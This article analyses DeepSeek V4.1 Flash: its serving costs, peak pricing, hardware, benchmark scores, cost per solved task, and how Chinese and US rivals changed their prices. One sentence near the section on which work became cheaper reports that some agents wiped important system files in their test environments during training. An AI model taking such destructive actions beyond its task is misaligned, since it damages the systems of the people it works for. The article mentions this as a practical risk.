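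### What peak pricing does for the hardware

A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and it pays for them around the clock. DeepSeek says its peak rates are meant to spread out demand, which reduces the number of chips it needs.

Suppose customers need 100 machines during the seven peak hours of a weekday and 50 during the other 17. The provider has to run 100 machines, which are 65% busy on average. If the higher peak price persuades customers to move a fifth of their peak work to other hours, the provider can do the same work with 80 machines that are 81% busy. This lowers the hardware cost per token.

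Some work is easier to reschedule than other work. A company can summarise its archive at night, but a programmer waiting for an agent to fix a bug needs the answer right away. DeepSeek has not said how much demand its price difference shifted.

DeepSeek also uses separate hardware for input and output. Ordinary eight-card machines process input, groups of 64 to 128 closely connected cards generate output, and the system automatically adjusts how much hardware each task gets as traffic changes. If customers suddenly send more long documents, DeepSeek can assign more machines to input without adding any to output.

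### Why the savings need scale

In its announcement, DeepSeek invited companies planning "a large-scale deployment with 2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster" to get in touch. It didn't present this as a minimum, and smaller hosts can use the open weights too, but several of the savings grow with the number of users.

V4.1 Flash cost less to run partly because each token uses only six of the 384 experts in a layer, or one in 64. Loading an expert's parameters takes the same time for one token as for a hundred, so a provider wants many tokens to use each expert at once. To give every expert an average of 100 tokens per step, it has to generate answers for about 6,400 users at the same time.

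All those users' caches have to fit in HBM. With V4.1 Flash, 6,400 sessions of 98,000 tokens each take up about 560 GB, or just under 9 GB per card in a group of 64. V4 Flash's cache would take up 35 GB per card, on top of the model's parameters. The smaller cache makes it easier to give the experts enough tokens to process.

The cheap cached rate also depends on a large storage system. DeepSeek keeps agents' caches for three days and chatbot users' caches for seven, 卜 reported. A programmer who stops on Friday evening can usually resume on Monday morning without paying to process everything again. The storage cluster holds about 100 pebibytes, enough for about 127 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash's cache if DeepSeek used it for nothing else.

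A smaller cache saves read bandwidth as well as storage space. By October a single DeepSeek cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day, or 1.8 billion a second. If 97% of them came from the cache, the cluster had to load about 1.6 terabytes a second on average. V4 Flash's larger cache would have required more than 6. The storage system can read up to about 11 terabytes a second, so the older cache would have used more than half of the read bandwidth even at average load, leaving much less room for busy periods.

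A small host gets the reduced computation and the smaller cache by running the model. But without a comparable storage system, it has to delete caches sooner, so its customers pay the uncached rate more often. This may partly explain why Doubleword charged less than DeepSeek for new input and output on V4 Flash but more for cached input.

### The chips behind the service

DeepSeek's September announcement and technical report don't identify the chips that served V4.1 Flash at launch. The clearest evidence comes from software DeepSeek published later. On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the system that runs its own services, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on the Ascend 950 and disclosed that these chips were already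 handling substantial customer traffic.

The Ascend service was fast enough for interactive use. Half of all requests got their first output token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). These numbers come from the same two-hour sample, in which most of the input was cached, so a customer who sends long new documents would wait longer.

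Each Ascend card processed 26,000 new input tokens a second, about a third of the 78,000 processed by the card DeepSeek compared it with, according to 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. DeepSeek didn't name the other card, but 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, concluded that it was probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code requires that generation of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's published speeds for its attention software are consistent with this, since the B200 is 3.2 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on input and 2.8 times as fast on output.

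V4.1 Flash's design makes it easier to use both makers' chips. The software expands the four-bit cache before the attention calculation, so a chip needs no special circuits for the four-bit format. For the search keys, DeepSeek chose a widely supported format even though others were more accurate in its tests.

Huawei's chips may also have contributed to the September price cut, as DeepSeek had suggested in its April forecast. 赵 reported that DeepSeek released six software components for the Ascend 950 in September. But DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how many of these chips it had at the time or what share of its traffic they carried.

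## How good the model was, and what a finished task cost

A cheaper token doesn't always make for cheaper work. Some models reason at greater length or take more steps than others, and some fail more often, so the customer has to pay for another attempt. A fairer comparison uses the cost of a task the model actually completes:

**cost per solved task = average bill per attempt ÷ success rate**

Suppose model A charges $1 per million tokens, uses 400,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Model B charges $5 per million, uses 90,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. An attempt costs 40 cents on A and 45 cents on B. But A needs an average of 2.5 attempts per success, and B needs about 1.1. A solved task therefore costs $1.00 on A and 50 cents on B, even though B's tokens are five times as expensive.

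OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends choosing a model by the economics of the full task, since a stronger one may need fewer attempts. Companies that sell expensive models benefit from this argument, but independent analysts agree with it. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls cost per task, not cost per token, the "true north star metric". Wallstreetcn's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* reports the same view from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

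Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 charges half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but *GPT-5.6 Sol (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, by Artificial Analysis, puts its cost per task only 10% lower, at $1.79 against $1.99. Sonnet 5 also scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, against 47 for Sol.

### DeepSeek's own results

In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1 Flash matched or beat the leading American models on three kinds of agent work:

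- DeepSWE v1.1 asks a model to fix real bugs in real software projects. V4.1 Flash scored 74.2%, Claude Opus 5 74.0% and Sol 73.0%.
- CyberGym asks it to reproduce known security flaws in real software. V4.1 Flash scored 88.1%, the highest result DeepSeek listed.
- Automation-Bench asks it to carry out office workflows in business software. V4.1 Flash again came first, 刘 reported.

The lead on DeepSWE is too small to mean much. DeepSeek seems to have treated Sol fairly on that test, because the score it reported for Sol was slightly higher than the 72.7% OpenAI had published.

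V4.1 Flash did worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Build Fast with AI reports a score of 90.9%, behind Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The test no longer separates the best models well, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index on 4 September because it was "saturated".

Harder tests showed larger gaps. Opus 5 scored 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, almost 20 points more than V4.1 Flash, and 37.0% on the programming test ProgramBench, where V4.1 Flash scored 20.3%, The Next Web reported. V4.1 Flash beat Opus 5 by 90.6% to 89.1% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, but lost by 31.2% to 51.8% on the harder version 4.0, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. When two models both solve about nine tasks in ten, the test can't show which would do better on harder ones. However, V4.1 Flash won Agent's Last Exam, a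 difficult test of long tasks with many steps, by 31.8% to 28.6%.

### What independent tests found

On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis gave V4.1 Flash 40 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into one score. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash scored higher than V4 Pro and cost about a quarter as much per token.

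Scores on this index are comparable only within one version. V4 Flash scored 50 at the end of July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but the company then replaced some tests with harder ones. On version 4.3, V4 Flash scored 35 and V4.1 Flash scored 40, so the new model was better.

The next table compares V4.1 Flash with Sol on six of the ten tests in version 4.3, both at their highest reasoning setting. The V4.1 Flash results come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*.

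| Test | What it asks for | V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 69% | 60% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long texts | 84% | 84% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 39% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Hard command-line tasks | 27% | 40% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about long professional documents | 13% | 27% |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts from memory, on a scale from −100 to 100 | −5 | 22 |

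The results support DeepSeek's claim about office workflows. V4.1 Flash and Sol also scored about the same on GDPval-AA, which rates models' work on realistic professional tasks (1,632 points and 1,624). The tie on long texts is reassuring because DeepSeek compressed the KV cache so heavily, but the compression could still hurt performance on other kinds of long input.

AA-Omniscience shows that V4.1 Flash is weak at recalling facts, which matters in everyday use. The benchmark deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, so a negative score means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Developers should get more reliable facts from V4.1 Flash if they supply the source text.

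### What each task cost

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives the model's results on version 4.3.2 of the index, where revisions to two tests lowered its score to 39. The table compares them with same-version results from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* and *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Cost per task means the average bill for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Artificial Analysis used DeepSeek's peak rates, so V4.1 Flash costs half as much per task off-peak. The words after the American models' names are their reasoning settings, and V4.1 Flash ran at its maximum.

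| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 39 | $0.135 | 89,000 | 5.2 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | 39 | $0.27 | 89,000 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh | 35 | $0.09 | 24,000 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 37 | $0.18 | 41,000 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 39 | $0.50 | 8,000 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 | 6.6 |
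| Claude Opus 5, low | 39 | $1.10 | 15,000 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 51 | $5.86 | 73,000 | 13.6 |

Reaching a score of 39 cost 3.7 times as much with Sol as with V4.1 Flash off-peak, and about 8 times as much with Opus 5. At peak hours, Sol cost 1.9 times as much as V4.1 Flash and Opus 5 cost 4 times as much. These gaps are much smaller than the 48-fold and 60-fold differences in the earlier agent job, which assumed that every model uses the same number of tokens. Sol at its medium setting reached the same score with less than a tenth of V4.1 Flash's output tokens and in less than half the time.

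V4.1 Flash was cheaper than Luna in the agent job at any time of day, but in these tests its higher token use made it 50% more expensive at peak. Off-peak, it was 25% cheaper. Output tokens cost $1.20 per million for both models during DeepSeek's peak hours, but V4.1 Flash produced more than twice as many, so its output cost about 11 cents per task, compared with 5 cents for Luna. V4.1 Flash scored two points higher.

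V4.1 Flash was not the cheapest model for its score at peak prices. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 42 on version 4.3 at $0.25 per task, according to Artificial Analysis. V4.1 Flash scored two points lower and cost slightly more at peak, but about half as much off-peak.

The average test task cost more with V4.1 Flash than with its predecessor, V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* puts V4 Flash at $0.22 per task at the higher peak rates of early September. V4.1 Flash was a better model and had lower prices on every kind of token, but it cost $0.27 per task because it used 44% more output tokens.

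On 8 September, during the two-day test before the release, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai ran a headline describing the new model as faster but also quicker to burn money. The longer outputs explain this better than greater speed does. A faster model could give the same impression by getting through more tokens in an hour, but Artificial Analysis later measured about 200 tokens a second for both models.

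Developers can reduce token use by lowering a model's reasoning setting. V4.1 Flash's setting runs from 1 to 100, according to DataNorth, and a lower setting saves money on easy tasks but reduces accuracy somewhat. Lowering Luna's setting one step from its highest halved the cost per task and reduced its score by only two points.

### What the October update changed

DeepSeek's 17 October release was a bigger improvement than the company's description, a "minor update", suggests. Its score on version 4.3.2 of the index rose from 39 to 45, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Artificial Analysis also counted 17% fewer output tokens across the full set of tests, 210 million instead of 253 million. The cost per task fell by only a cent, to $0.26 at peak, partly because input made up more than half of the bill.

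The update therefore gave customers better results at about the same cost. Sol's closest setting was now "xhigh", which scored 44 and cost $1.18 per task, 4.5 times as much as V4.1 Flash at peak prices. Opus 5 at its medium setting matched V4.1 Flash's new score of 45, for $2.19 per task. Newer American models remained well ahead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, at $3.26 and $7.63 per task.

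DeepSeek's own tests also showed progress on difficult work. Scores rose from 31.2% to 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 36.8% to 42.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, according to vLLM's guide to running the model. Only the model's parameters changed, not its design, according to the guide, so DeepSeek's cost per token should have stayed about the same. The new version scored 77% on DeepSWE, but Opus 5 still led on seven of the 11 tests DeepSeek published, Riley reported.

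### Which work became cheaper

V4.1 Flash saved the most money on work that software can check, such as a bug fix that has to pass a set of tests. If Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks cost as much as the index average, a solved task costs $1.00 on V4.1 Flash at peak prices ($0.27 per attempt ÷ a 27% success rate) and about $5 on Sol at its highest setting ($1.99 ÷ 40%). V4.1 Flash fails more often, but each attempt costs about one-seventh as much.

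The result can change when a person has to check each attempt, because that cost belongs in the formula too:

**cost per solved task = (bill per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate**

On the same figures, Sol becomes cheaper once checking costs more than about $3.30 per attempt, which is a little over three minutes of checking by an employee who costs $60 an hour. On GDP.pdf, where Sol succeeds twice as often, the threshold is $1.33, or 80 seconds. A lawyer who has to read every answer closely would spend less overall with Sol, even though its bill is seven times as high.

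The October update raised these thresholds. Based on DeepSeek's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and average costs from Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 at its highest setting was cheaper per finished task than the September version when checking each attempt cost more than about $8. For the October version, the threshold was about $25.

Retries also help less than the formula implies, because a model may fail at the same task every time. A company can avoid this by trying V4.1 Flash first and sending only its failures to Sol. If V4.1 Flash succeeds on 69% of tasks, as it did on AutomationBench, this costs about $0.89 per task at peak, compared with $1.99 for Sol alone. If it succeeds on 27%, as it did on Terminal-Bench, the cost rises to $1.72 and the saving falls from 55% to 14%. The approach works only if the company can detect failures cheaply.

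An agent that fails can also do damage. According to The Next Web, which cited DeepSeek's technical report, some agents wiped important system files in their test environments during training. A company that lets an agent change its live systems may save more by avoiding one such accident than by choosing cheaper tokens.

For office workflows, V4.1 Flash cost less than Sol and succeeded more often. For simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting customer emails, Luna could be cheaper than V4.1 Flash at any hour, since its lower settings cost between 1 and 9 cents per task. Sol and Opus 5 were still worth their price for hard problems where mistakes were expensive, and when someone was waiting for the answer.

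## How Chinese providers responded on price

DeepSeek's Chinese rivals mostly left the prices of their existing models unchanged after 10 September. Xiaomi, Alibaba and Moonshot released new models that cost less than their predecessors, Tencent and Meituan offered temporary discounts, and Zhipu and MiniMax kept their listed rates. No company is on record as describing its move as a response to DeepSeek. There is better evidence that DeepSeek was responding to its rivals. Alibaba and Zhipu had undercut it in August, and Morgan Stanley analysts gave this as one reason for its price cut.

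### Alibaba and Zhipu moved first

In July and August the Chinese price war seemed to be ending. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July at 100 yuan per million output tokens, nearly five times the price of its K2.5 model, according to 虎嗅's *K3涨价5倍、估值半年翻7倍* (2026). DeepSeek raised its prices a month later. 虎嗅's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026) interpreted the increases as a shift from winning market share to charging sustainable prices.

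Small models soon became cheaper again. On the evening of 26 August Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3-Flash at 0.8 yuan per million tokens for uncached input and 2.8 yuan for output. That was a tenth of the price of its flagship, GLM-5.3, and a temporary offer halved it, according to 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). At noon the next day Alibaba cut the price of Qwen3.8-Flash from 1 yuan to 0.8 for input and from 3 yuan to 2.7 for output, according to 第一财经's *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026). Alibaba gave no reason, but it was probably reacting to Zhipu, since its new prices matched Zhipu's list price for input and were 0.1 yuan lower for output.

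DeepSeek was then charging 1.5 yuan for uncached input and 4.5 yuan for output off-peak, and twice as much at peak. Morgan Stanley's analysts, cited by Wallstreetcn, attributed its September cut to competition from the two cheaper models and the approaching release of V4.1 Flash. Both rival models also scored slightly higher than V4 Flash on Artificial Analysis' index, which made a higher price hard to justify. DeepSeek mentioned only its cheaper model design. The explanations are compatible, since lower costs made the cut affordable and competition gave DeepSeek a reason to pass the saving on.

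Morgan Stanley concluded that DeepSeek was still more expensive than Zhipu and Alibaba after the cut. It compared the average of DeepSeek's peak and off-peak rates with Zhipu's half-price offer and the price Alibaba charged before 27 August. Using Alibaba's current price would have widened the gap.

The ranking changes for agents because DeepSeek charges much less for cached input. Alibaba charges 0.1 yuan per million cached input tokens, according to 界面新闻's *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026), and Zhipu's list price is 0.23 yuan. The table applies each company's rates, in yuan per million tokens, to the earlier agent job with 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. The half-price row assumes Zhipu's offer also covered cached input.

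| Model | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Job, 95% cached | Job, nothing cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, early September, off-peak | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.68 | 15.45 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 1.09 | 10.40 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 2.18 | 20.80 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 8.27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 0.23 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.87 | 8.28 |
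| GLM-5.3-Flash, half-price offer | 0.115 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 | 4.14 |

Off-peak, this cache-heavy job cost slightly more on DeepSeek's model than on Alibaba's before the cut, and a third less afterwards. At peak hours, DeepSeek's model still cost more than Alibaba's but less than Zhipu's. For work with no caching, both rivals were cheaper at any time of day. Alibaba and Zhipu therefore had little reason to cut prices on their small models again in September.

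### What changed after 10 September

The next table lists the main moves by DeepSeek's rivals. Prices are for a million tokens of uncached input and output.

| Company and product | Before | After | Date | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, V4.1 Flash in its work apps | – | Discount for two weeks | 10 September | Temporary discount |
| Alibaba, models that process sound and video | Older model's price | Audio input over 98% cheaper per hour | 18 September | Cheaper new model |
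| Xiaomi, MiMo Pro | $1 and $3 | $0.435 and $0.87 | By 22 September | Cheaper new model |
| Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | $0.75 and $2.95 (standard price) | $0.30 and $1.20 | On offer on 22 September | Temporary discount |
| MiniMax, M3 | $0.30 and $1.20 | The same | 22 September | No change |
| Moonshot, Kimi flagship | $3 and $15 | 33% lower | 24 October | Cheaper new model |
| ByteDance, small models in Doubao Work | A higher charge against users' quotas | A multiplier of 0.01 | By 23 November | Cut to an existing price |
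| Zhipu, GLM flagship | $1.40 and $4.40 | The same | 2 December | No change |

Only ByteDance lowered what customers paid for existing models, and it did so in an app. The other price cuts either came with a new model or were temporary. A company that launches a cheaper model can keep earning the old price from customers who don't switch, and a temporary discount can end without an announced price rise.

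### Cheaper new models from Xiaomi and Alibaba

Xiaomi released and open-sourced its MiMo-V2.6 series on 22 September. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists the new Pro model at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output. These prices are 57% and 71% below the $1 and $3 that Franzen listed for the previous Pro model on the day of DeepSeek's launch. The small Flash model's input price rose, and the sum of its input and output prices rose from $0.40 to $0.42.

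Xiaomi's new prices exactly match DeepSeek's old ones. DeepSeek charged $0.435 and $0.87 for V4 Pro until 16 August, and $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash, which are Xiaomi's prices for MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Xiaomi seems to have used DeepSeek's old price list as its benchmark, which suggests that it was competing with DeepSeek on price. But the match doesn't show that the 10 September cut prompted the new prices, because DeepSeek had dropped the old rates more than three weeks earlier.

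The saving for existing Xiaomi customers may also have been smaller than the two lists suggest. 东方财富网's *智谱创调整新低市值跌回3000亿港元 大模型赛道掀新一轮降价潮* (2026) described the new Pro model's cost per task as holding at $0.13, which would be surprising if prices had just fallen by more than half. The same article put MiMo-V2.6-Pro's price at between a twentieth and a sixtieth of that of foreign models with similar ability.

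Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, released on 18 September, takes text, images, sound and video. 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) reports that an hour of audio input became over 98% cheaper and an hour of combined audio and video over 93% cheaper. The article's performance comparison is with the older Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and its price comparison probably is too. If so, part of the reduction comes from replacing a Plus model with a smaller Flash one, although the new model scored 26% higher on average across 30 tests.

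This was a large price cut for a company that transcribes meetings or translates videos, but it had little to do with V4.1 Flash, which reads text and images. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, still cost $2 for input and $6 for output on 22 September, at least ten times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak.

### Why Zhipu and MiniMax could wait

GLM-5.3 cost $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output on both of Franzen's lists. 字母榜's *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树* (2026) noted that Zhipu had also kept its price unchanged when it released the model on 14 August, three days before DeepSeek's increase took effect. Its successor, GLM-5.4, reached developers on 2 December at the same price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Zhipu described the new model as matching the ability of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, so its customers got a more capable model for the same price.

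Morgan Stanley's analysts said that Chinese companies increasingly sell an expensive flagship alongside a cheap, fast model and compete on price mainly with the cheap one. Zhipu fits this pattern well. Its GLM-5.3-Flash already cost less than V4.1 Flash for new input and output, so Zhipu could compete at the low end of the market without changing its flagship's price.

Zhipu was even charging more for its coding subscription. When it opened a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's retail site, on 2 September, the middle plan cost 538 yuan a month, up from 149 yuan earlier in the year. The cheapest plan had risen from 49 to 118 yuan and the most expensive from 469 to 1,078, according to 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026). Zhipu said the new plans deduct points according to the tokens a customer uses, which makes the allowance easier to predict, and deduct half as many points outside peak hours.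 This explains the new way of counting usage but not the 3.6-fold increase in the middle plan's price.

MiniMax had less need to react because it had halved M3's price in June. At $0.30 and $1.20, M3 cost the same as V4.1 Flash did at peak and twice V4.1 Flash's off-peak price. Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, promoted LongCat-2.0 at the same two prices, about 60% below its standard rate. The matching prices don't show whether Meituan was following MiniMax, DeepSeek or neither.

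### Tencent as investor, partner and rival

Tencent was DeepSeek's largest outside investor but also sold competing models. It became a launch partner for V4.1 Flash, and on 10 September it added the model to WorkBuddy, its office assistant, and CodeBuddy, its programming tool. 刘 reports that Tencent called this an exclusive joint launch in China and offered a two-week discount. The other official partner was OpenCode, an independent coding tool.

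Tencent addressed the conflict in a social media post: "We have our own models too, but open source beats private". It also called V4.1 Flash a solid model with clear improvements in text and agent work. 刘's report mentions no matching price cut for Tencent's own models.

The arrangement makes sense if Tencent earns more from its apps than from its models. A cheap, capable model makes WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy more attractive, and if DeepSeek gains users, Tencent's stake in it becomes more valuable. The open weights also limit Tencent's dependence on DeepSeek, because Tencent could run the model on its own servers. The drawback is that V4.1 Flash takes customers away from Tencent's own models within its apps.

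Tencent's offer is the September move most clearly linked to V4.1 Flash. But Tencent was helping DeepSeek sell the model, so the offer is weak evidence that DeepSeek forced a competitor to cut prices.

ByteDance did something similar in November, when its work assistant, Doubao Work, added models from other companies and reduced how much of a customer's quota two popular models use. It set the multiplier for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and its own Doubao 2.1 Lite to 0.01, so work that would use 100 units of quota at a multiplier of 1 used one unit. Together with a small free allowance, this made more than 80% of everyday office tasks free, according to 钛媒体's *豆包工作下调多款模型消耗倍率，超八成日常任务免费用*.

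ByteDance's cut applied to app users, not to developers who pay for Doubao through the API. The cut also put DeepSeek's model on the same terms as ByteDance's own. For Tencent and ByteDance, cheap models had become a way to attract users to workplace software, regardless of who made them.

### Moonshot's lower price and higher bills

Moonshot had a good reason not to join a price war in September, since lower prices could have attracted more customers than it could serve. K3 had drawn so much traffic in July that the company temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions, according to 虎嗅's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026).

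It lowered its price on 24 October with the release of K3.1 Pro, which cost 33% less per token than K3. The new model needed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens for the same task, however, as 中国企业家杂志's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) reported. If the mix of token types stayed the same, the bill for a task changed as follows:

- At 1.6 times the tokens: 0.67 × 1.6 = 1.07, or 7% more than on K3
- At 2.4 times the tokens: 0.67 × 2.4 = 1.61, or 61% more than on K3

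K3.1 Pro would cost more than K3 for the same task if it used more than 1.5 times as many tokens. Customers did get a better model for the money, as K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, which ranked it fourth in the world.

Subscribers quickly noticed the extra consumption. 李 reports in *单Token降价撞上Agent高消耗，Kimi K3.1 Pro上线48小时即致歉，补偿25%用量* that one subscriber on the 199-yuan monthly plan used 70% of a five-hour allowance by having the model install a single add-on. On 26 October Moonshot apologised and restored a quarter of each subscriber's monthly allowance. It also promised to reduce unnecessary output and to start fewer helper agents.

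Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by 李, expected prices per token to keep falling for a while, but he also expected agents to push up the total cost of using AI. He thought unlimited monthly plans would give way to a basic fee plus metered charges for complex tasks. Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, recommended sending about 80% of routine requests to small models and keeping the most powerful hardware for long agent tasks.

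中国企业家杂志 wrote that the pressures on Moonshot included DeepSeek's low prices, a shortage of computing power and a planned stock market listing. The new price suggests that Moonshot was responding more to OpenAI than to DeepSeek. It cut K3's $3 and $15 by a third to $2 and $10, the same prices OpenAI had charged for GPT-6 Sol since 22 September. K3.1 Pro also competed with the most capable models rather than with small, cheap ones like V4.1 Flash.

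### Who set off the cuts

Chinese financial media treated these moves as one event. On 25 September 东方财富网 described a new round of price cuts by DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and others, which investors feared would hurt Zhipu. It also reported that investors saw cheaper models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a key signal that the leading companies were starting a price war.

The timing suggests that DeepSeek's cut was only one of several causes. Alibaba cut its prices in August, before DeepSeek did, so DeepSeek's cut can't have caused Alibaba's. Xiaomi's prices came 12 days after DeepSeek's cut, but companies usually plan a new series of models well before release, and Xiaomi copied its prices from an older DeepSeek list. Moonshot waited more than six weeks, and OpenAI also halved its prices during that time.

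Goldman Sachs expected prices at the cheap end of the API market to stay under pressure as more models appeared in the second half of the year. Morgan Stanley thought profit margins would prevent a disorderly price war and that companies would compete more on performance and on the products around their models. Both forecasts looked reasonable by early December. Small models had stayed cheap, Moonshot's flagship had become cheaper per token, and Zhipu's flagship had kept its price.

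### What regulators said about selling below cost

On 20 September, ten days after DeepSeek's cut, Shu Wei, deputy head and spokesman of China's State Administration for Market Regulation, told a press conference that "price wars cannot win the future" (政知见, *市场监管总局：对带头开展恶意低价竞争的企业，进行成本调查和价格检查*, 2026). He said the agency would examine the costs and prices of companies that lead "malicious" low-price competition and strictly punish offenders.

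Shu didn't mention AI models. The regulator was continuing a campaign against what Chinese officials call "involution", competition so intense that nobody in an industry gains from it. By the end of August, officials had handled 29,000 cases of shoddy goods sold at low prices. The planned inspections focused on physical products, online shops and wholesale markets. At a briefing on 7 July, officials had named cars, solar panels and lithium batteries as high-risk industries, according to 新京报's *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争* (2026).

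The planned legal changes could still affect AI companies. The regulator wants to speed up a revision of the Price Law, is considering new rules on dumping (selling below cost to drive out competitors), and will help industry associations write standards for calculating costs. If it applied such rules to AI, it would have to decide what each type of token costs to produce and whether to include the cost of training the model.

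DeepSeek could cite its more efficient design as evidence that it cut its price after its costs fell. A permanent offer of free or nearly free work, like ByteDance's in November, might be harder to defend, depending on how the regulator treated income from the rest of the app.

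## How US providers responded on price

On 22 September, twelve days after DeepSeek's cut, OpenAI released two models that cost at most half as much as their predecessors. GPT-6 Luna, the smaller one, cost $0.10 per million tokens for uncached input and $0.50 for output. V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak, and twice that at peak. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model for coding and professional work, cost $2 and $10. OpenAI confirmed that the prices were permanent rather than introductory, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*.

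OpenAI halved Sol's prices and Luna's input price, and cut Luna's output price by 58%. Together with the July cut, this made Luna's input 90% cheaper and its output 92% cheaper in less than eleven weeks. Only two OpenAI models had ever cost less than Luna, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*, and both were much weaker. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier in September at $10 for input and $50 for output.

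### Luna against V4.1 Flash

Luna's weak point was cached input. OpenAI charged $0.01 per million cached tokens, more than three times DeepSeek's off-peak rate. The earlier agent job, with 10 million input tokens (95% of them cached) and 100,000 output tokens, costs the following on Luna:

- 9.5 million cached tokens at $0.01 per million: $0.095
- 0.5 million uncached tokens at $0.10 per million: $0.05
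- 0.1 million output tokens at $0.50 per million: $0.05

The total on Luna is 19.5 cents, compared with 16.35 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and 32.7 cents at peak. DeepSeek is 16% cheaper for most of the week, and Luna is 40% cheaper during Beijing's busy hours. A service with steady traffic around the clock would pay DeepSeek an average of 19.8 cents for the same job, almost the same as Luna's price. OpenAI also charges $0.125 per million tokens for new input that it writes to the cache. If all the new input cost that much, Luna's total would be just under 21 cents.

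With this amount of output, V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Luna off-peak once about 90% of the input comes from the cache. At peak, Luna is cheaper however much is cached. With no caching, the job costs $1.05 on Luna and $1.56 on V4.1 Flash off-peak.

DeepSeek has a price advantage in very long sessions. When a prompt (everything sent to the model in one request) exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles Luna's input rates and raises its output rate by 50%. DeepSeek lists no such surcharge. At Luna's long-prompt rates, the agent job costs 36.5 cents, more than it costs on V4.1 Flash at peak rates.

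OpenAI has its own discount for customers who can wait. It halves Luna's rates for batch work, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Having Luna read 10 million tokens of new documents this way would cost about 53 cents, a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price. Batch work doesn't suit an agent, which needs each answer before its next step.

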